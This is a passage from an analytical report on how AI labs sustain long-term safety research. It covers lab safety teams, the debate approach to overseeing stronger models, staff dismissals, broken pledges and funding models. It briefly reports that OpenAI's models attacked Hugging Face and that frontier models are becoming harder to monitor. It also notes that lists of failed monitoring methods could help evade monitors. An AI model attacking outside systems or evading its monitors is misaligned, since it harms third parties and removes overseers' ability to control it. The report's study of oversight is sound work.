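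Having a sponsor is one likely reason Google DeepMind's group survived. According to a DeepMind recruitment notice, the group had four leaders and an executive sponsor, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. But Superalignment was also led by a co-founder, Sutskever. The difference may be that Legg did not try to remove the chief executive, or that DeepMind's group had more people who could speak for it. With only one surviving team, we can't tell which of these mattered.

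The group also made itself useful to Google. It wrote much of the first version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how Google should respond to dangerous capabilities, and many other teams now work on it too. Rohin Shah, who heads the group, and Farquhar believe the framework helped Google start on safeguards well before it needed them. Shah argued in a December 2025 interview with Wiblin that getting safety work implemented within a frontier company's competing constraints was a bigger challenge than deciding what to do.

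To be useful, the group had to take on Gemini's everyday problems, which it used to avoid because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor proxies for future risks. Its Deep Alignment programme now works closely with the Gemini teams to get the group's methods into production. Shah and Farquhar give a scientific reason for the change: current models may be similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research for progress to carry over. They may well be right, but a group that wanted to keep its budget would also have had reason to reach that conclusion.

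Work on its long-term questions continues. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) listed interpretability and scalable oversight among its subjects in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, and both still have teams in 2026 under new names. The oversight researchers study Superalignment's central problem, how a weak supervisor can train a stronger system. Their main approach is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge who knows less than they do. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard ones, so that the opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. The group proposes that the opponent give a probability for each claim and that the dishonest debater then say which probability is unreasonable, which the dishonest debater can't do because the flaw is too well hidden.

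This theory is public, but most of the team's recent experiments on debate are not. Outsiders can therefore see that DeepMind was still paying for this research in July 2026, shortly before its change of leadership, but cannot judge how much progress it had made.

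## Effects on trust, and ways to protect long research

Outsiders can see little of a lab's safety research, so they judge it mostly by whether the lab keeps its promises and by what its staff say. A broken promise should lower their trust more than a closed team does. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is as likely as not to be serious about safety. A serious lab would break a clear pledge 10% of the time, and an unserious one 60% of the time. If the lab breaks its pledge, Bayes' rule gives:

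P(serious, given a broken pledge) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 14%

Serious labs also close safety teams when they reorganise, so a closure is weaker evidence that a lab is not serious. Suppose a serious lab would close a given safety team 30% of the time and an unserious one 50%. An observer who thought a lab was 50% likely to be serious should then lower that only to 38% after a closure.

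The end of Superalignment does not by itself show that OpenAI stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, since a lab can care about a risk and still give the compute to other teams every quarter. Many people drew that conclusion, partly because the closure coincided with the dispute over the 20% compute pledge. A commentary in Lawfare said the best explanation was that OpenAI "is no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously", which fairly reflects how the closure looked from outside.

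Changes in wording have a similar effect. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company's tax filing for 2024 no longer mentioned safety in its mission. The two previous filings referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity", and older ones to "safe AI technology". The change did not affect anyone's experiments, but it removed wording that critics could have quoted to the board. OpenAI replied that the new wording served the same goal, but Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, thought the change would make it hard to hold the company's boards accountable for safety.

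### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. OpenAI did not close a team, but the case is relevant because long research depends on staff who are willing to stay and to report bad news.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research organisation OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang had co-led the programme on safety cases.

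OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that "a thorough investigation found" the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It also denied, in Chan's paraphrase, that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out", and added that its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no specifics, but an employer can have proper reasons to withhold them, including the former employees' privacy and the sensitivity of the information.

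The researchers put their side in an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they leaked anything to the press or dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each case is different:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says he followed the policies as they then stood, during an investigation for which the company was still writing the rules.
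- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

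The two accounts overlap more than the public quarrel suggests. Wang accepts that she opened the email, and a company could treat that as a violation even if it was an accident. The main dispute is whether OpenAI's policies were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and colleagues say that people were making them up as the investigation went along. A dated copy of the rules would do much to settle Korbak's case, and the IT request would do the same for Wang's. OpenAI presumably holds both records. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, took a middle position, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets without limit, but he thought it mattered a great deal what kind of information they had supposedly mishandled.

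Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. In mid-November OpenAI announced a pilot in which METR and three other organisations assess its models on site.

Their other fear, that colleagues would stop speaking up, is harder to check. Suppose three employees notice the same fault and each has a 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. If a dismissal makes them more cautious and each person's chance drops to 20%, the chance of at least one report falls to 49%. This drop could happen even if OpenAI was entirely justified, because the remaining employees don't know exactly what was allowed. The letter's request for written rules on working with outside safety organisations is therefore probably its most useful one. OpenAI could grant it without conceding anything about the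 three cases.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had worked at the company for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals.

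Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson as calling his colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices. Robinson objected to OpenAI's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving its guardrails. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable".

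The argument can be put as a product:

expected damage = number of failures × damage per failure

If better guardrails halve the number of failures while more capable systems triple the damage from each one, expected damage rises by 50%. So OpenAI's claim that its safeguards are improving and Robinson's claim that its method is becoming less safe can both be right.

His remedy was to run labs like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. Aviation and nuclear power learned many of their rules from accidents, so their approach also depends partly on trial and error. But those industries do plan for the failures they already know about, and by October OpenAI knew about several. The company responded that it was tightening the security of its research and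 testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

Other skeptical readers, quoted by 爱范儿, wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. The request is reasonable, but we would learn more from the disclosures about who speaks out than about whether they are right. People who have made enough money can afford to resign and publish, while equally worried colleagues with mortgages may stay silent.

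### Who stays and who joins

Labs do not routinely publish turnover figures for their safety staff, and resignation essays are no substitute. The most useful comparison covers all employees. In its *State of Talent Report* (2025), the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of people who joined Anthropic were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

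These gaps grow over the life of a long project. If people kept leaving at the same rate, a team of ten at Anthropic would have about five of its original members after six years (0.8³ = 0.51), and a team of ten at OpenAI would have about three (0.67³ = 0.30). Safety researchers may behave differently from other staff, and the estimates predate the events of 2026. Still, even the lab with the best retention in the comparison would lose about half the team, so anyone planning six years of research has to assume that new people will take over most of it.

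Long service at OpenAI is also rare because the company grew quickly. Its staff more than doubled in less than a year during Robinson's time there. He described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", but that would be true of anyone who joined before that growth and stayed, even if few people had left.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, about double an estimate for 2022. OpenAI could still recruit experienced safety researchers after it closed Superalignment. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang returned in 2025 after leading a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. If OpenAI has a problem, it is more with keeping such people than with attracting them.

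OpenAI staff were still speaking out in the summer of 2026. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among those who signed Pacing the Frontier, the July 2026 petition for an international effort on ways to slow automated AI development. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is safer than objecting alone, so the number is weak evidence of what a single researcher would do about a worrying result.

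### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's safety promises have also come into doubt. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic removed this unilateral commitment. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also found that tests gave ambiguous answers about when models had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had moved slowly. It promised instead a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk.

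The argument about competitors is serious, and Anthropic has acted consistently with it. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman backed the plan. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A lab gives up nothing by committing to pause while models are weak, and the commitment becomes hard to keep just when it starts to matter. OpenAI's compute pledge had the same weakness, because it helped with recruitment immediately but required chips only later. Anthropic at least changed its text openly and explained why, whereas OpenAI maintained that it was keeping its pledge while describing it in new terms. Observers will now expect labs to revise any promise that depends on their own goodwill.

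Two resignations had also drawn attention in February 2026. Tech Brew (2026) reported that a researcher named Sharma left Anthropic after feeling constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT. She doubted that OpenAI would keep its promises to stop adverts from influencing answers once the adverts brought in revenue. In September a researcher who had worked at both companies resigned and accused them of gambling with people's lives, according to InternetUA's summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

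On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Its organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

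That range makes the statement striking but hard to interpret. An accelerationist may sign because Anthropic's warnings seem hypocritical, while a safety researcher may sign because the warnings seem correct and the company ignores them. The signatures show that distrust of Anthropic is widespread among people who follow the subject closely. Because the signatories chose themselves, we can't use their number to estimate how common that view is, and it doesn't measure anything about Anthropic's models.

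### Lost trust and worse safety

A lab can lose trust while its practices improve, or gain trust while they worsen. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the year and a half after OpenAI closed Superalignment, its grade rose from a D+ in December 2024 to a C in July 2025 and a C+ in December 2025, although the questions changed between editions. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic also received a C+, the highest overall grade, and Google DeepMind received a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to control systems that exceed human abilities.

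Max Tegmark, the institute's president, signed the November statement against Anthropic. This is consistent with the index ranking Anthropic first, because the best company in a group can still be unsafe. But his signature is a reason to read the index as the work of a campaigning organisation, even though outside experts do the grading. The index also relies heavily on what companies publish, so a lab can raise its grade by documenting what it already does. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face seven months after the index gave the company a C+.

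Evidence about safety itself has to come from models, tests and incidents, and the letter from the dismissed researchers contains some. Korbak and colleagues write that people are becoming less able to monitor frontier models, and that Korbak had been looking for the cause of such a decline in OpenAI's Astra models. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called this kind of monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Because the company and its critics agree on this, the claim is more reliable than anything either has said about the dismissals.

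However, Constantin reports that in the same week as the dismissals, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model because it had failed the company's safety tests. Because a test result prompted that decision, it is better evidence than the earlier training pauses that somebody inside the company can still refuse to go ahead, although OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time.

The petitions and tests provide little evidence about long-horizon research. If OpenAI had kept Superalignment, its models in 2026 might have behaved exactly as they did, because the team was working on systems that did not exist yet. Any harm from disbanding the team would appear later.

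### A compute pledge that someone can check

A pledge protects research only if managers would be caught breaking it. It therefore has to specify what total the research share is measured against and when the resources are due, and an auditor has to check it. For example, a lab could promise that at least 5% of all the computing it does each quarter will go to research on supervising future systems, and let an outside firm publish the percentage. A quarterly minimum would stop managers from postponing the whole amount to the last year.

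A pledge of computing power should also count calculations rather than chips, because a safety team may be given old hardware, as Superalignment's researchers complained they were. If a team has 10 of a lab's 100 chips, but they run at a third of the speed of the rest, it has 10% of the chips and only 3.6% of the computing power (3.3 out of 93.3).

American research agencies have operated under a rule of this type. A law required agencies with outside research budgets above $100 million to spend at least 2.5% of that money on small businesses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed 2006 to 2011 and found in 2013 that eight of the 11 agencies had not consistently complied. Defining the budget base and auditing the spending exposed these failures but did not prevent them. An AI lab could also easily evade such a rule by relabeling the monitoring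 of its products as safety research. The auditor would therefore need to judge the purpose of the work, which few accounting firms could do.

### Closing criteria and notice

If a lab published in advance its criteria for ending a research line, outsiders could see whether the line had failed or the lab had changed its mind. Alphabet's X laboratory sets such criteria internally. Clinical trials are a stronger example, because the criteria are part of the trial's plan and an independent board monitors the results. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative stopped a trial of hormone treatment in 16,608 women after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5, because breast cancer cases had exceeded a limit set beforehand.

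A team looking for a way to supervise superhuman systems has no measure of progress as definite as the number of cancers in a medical trial. A partial substitute is to publish predictions, as DeepMind's interpretability researchers did when they tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against a simple probe. A larger weakness of progress criteria is that labs mostly close research lines because they find a better use for the people and chips, which the criteria do nothing to prevent. The lab would also have to promise a period of notice, perhaps a year, in which the team could finish its experiments and hand over what it had learned. This modest promise may be easier for a lab in a race to keep than a promised share of the chips.

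### An archive of code and negative results

An archive is meant to keep research usable after the team that did it is gone. If researchers deposit their code, data and failed experiments as they go, their successors at any lab can avoid repeating the failures. Alphabet's X published its research on making fuel from seawater, and OpenAI released code that let others work on weak-to-strong generalization. Neither release is a full archive, and the published record of OpenAI's Superalignment team consists mostly of things that worked.

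Code also ages, as OpenAI's first robotics team found when it reran an old controller on newer equipment. Safety results can also be sensitive, since a list of failed monitoring methods could help anyone trying to get past a monitor. The October dismissals suggest how risky it is for researchers to decide alone what to share. A lab could reduce that risk by agreeing at the start of a project which results it will publish, which it will share only with other safety teams, and after how long.

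### Money and researchers outside the labs

A research line with outside funding does not depend on a lab's quarterly budget. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million and computing time, and its first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI helped pay for the fund, but closing all of its own alignment teams would not end any of these projects.

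The fund's weakness is its small size. Its £27 million is worth roughly $36 million, which would have paid for a little over three days of Anthropic's R&D computing in 2025. That is enough for theory and for experiments on small open models, where much of the work on weak supervision now takes place, but not for a test on a frontier model. Grants also end, and a government can change its priorities as easily as a company can.

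Independent institutes such as METR can keep a research team together for longer, but they need labs to give them access to the strongest models. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and the November pilot is a first step. But a lab can withdraw access, so an institute that expects to need it next year has a reason to soften this year's report. Korbak's account points to another vulnerability. An outside auditor learns a great deal by talking with particular employees, who will say less if they think they could lose their jobs for it. A contract that guarantees access for several years and specifies what staff may discuss would help with both problems.

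### Evidence from the Howard Hughes investigators

Biomedical research offers the best evidence that patient funding changes what scientists do. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding American life science. In the period they studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funded individual scientists for five years at a time. Its first review was lenient, and scientists whose appointments ended got two more years of funding to wind down. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lasted about three years, paid for a specified project, and stopped if the renewal failed.

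Good scientists are more likely to win HHMI appointments, so simply comparing appointees with other scientists would mislead. The economists compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI appointees, then compared how each group's output changed over time.

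| Outcome after appointment | HHMI investigators relative to similar scientists |
|---|---|
| All publications | 39% more |
| Publications among the 1% most cited | 96% more |
| Publications cited less than the scientist's own worst earlier work | 35% more |

The last row is as important as the second. HHMI's investigators produced more failures as well as more major successes, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. They also moved into new subjects more often. If HHMI had only picked people who were about to do well anyway, there would be no obvious reason for the extra failures.

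The study cannot separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effects of HHMI's other practices. HHMI also gave its investigators more freedom, expert feedback, prestige and generous funding, and it may have spotted promise that their earlier records did not show. The findings are even harder to apply to AI safety, because a biologist's peers can recognise an important result within a few years, while nobody may know whether a method for controlling superhuman systems works until such a system exists. HHMI's experience is good evidence for long terms and a gradual exit, but it is less useful for deciding how to conduct the review at the end of the term.

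### The case against protection

Protected research can fail for years while using resources that better work could have used. Suppose a lab starts ten research lines, each costing 1 unit a year, and two of them would succeed after five years. If it protects all ten for the full period, it spends 50 units, or 25 for each success. Now suppose it reviews them after two years and correctly ends six of the eight failures. If the review also keeps both good lines, the lab spends 20 units before it and 12 after, or 16 for each success. But if the review mistakenly ends one of the good lines, the lab spends 29 units on a single success, which is more than the 25 it would have spent per success without a review.

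On these numbers, an early review is worthwhile only if it recognises about six in ten of the good lines. That was probably achievable for protein-structure prediction, which had a blind test every two years. It may not be achievable for research on supervising superhuman systems, which is the best argument for giving such research a longer term than a lab would give a product. However, people with a failing idea will also have reason to use this argument.

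DeepMind's interpretability team shows the danger of guaranteeing resources for a particular method. If the lab had guaranteed five years of chips for SAE research in 2024, the researchers might have kept improving a tool that performed worse than a simple probe, because admitting they were wrong would have meant giving up the chips. Instead, the team was secure and had enough freedom to publish the bad result and choose another method. A guarantee attached to the people and the research question would also have allowed this.
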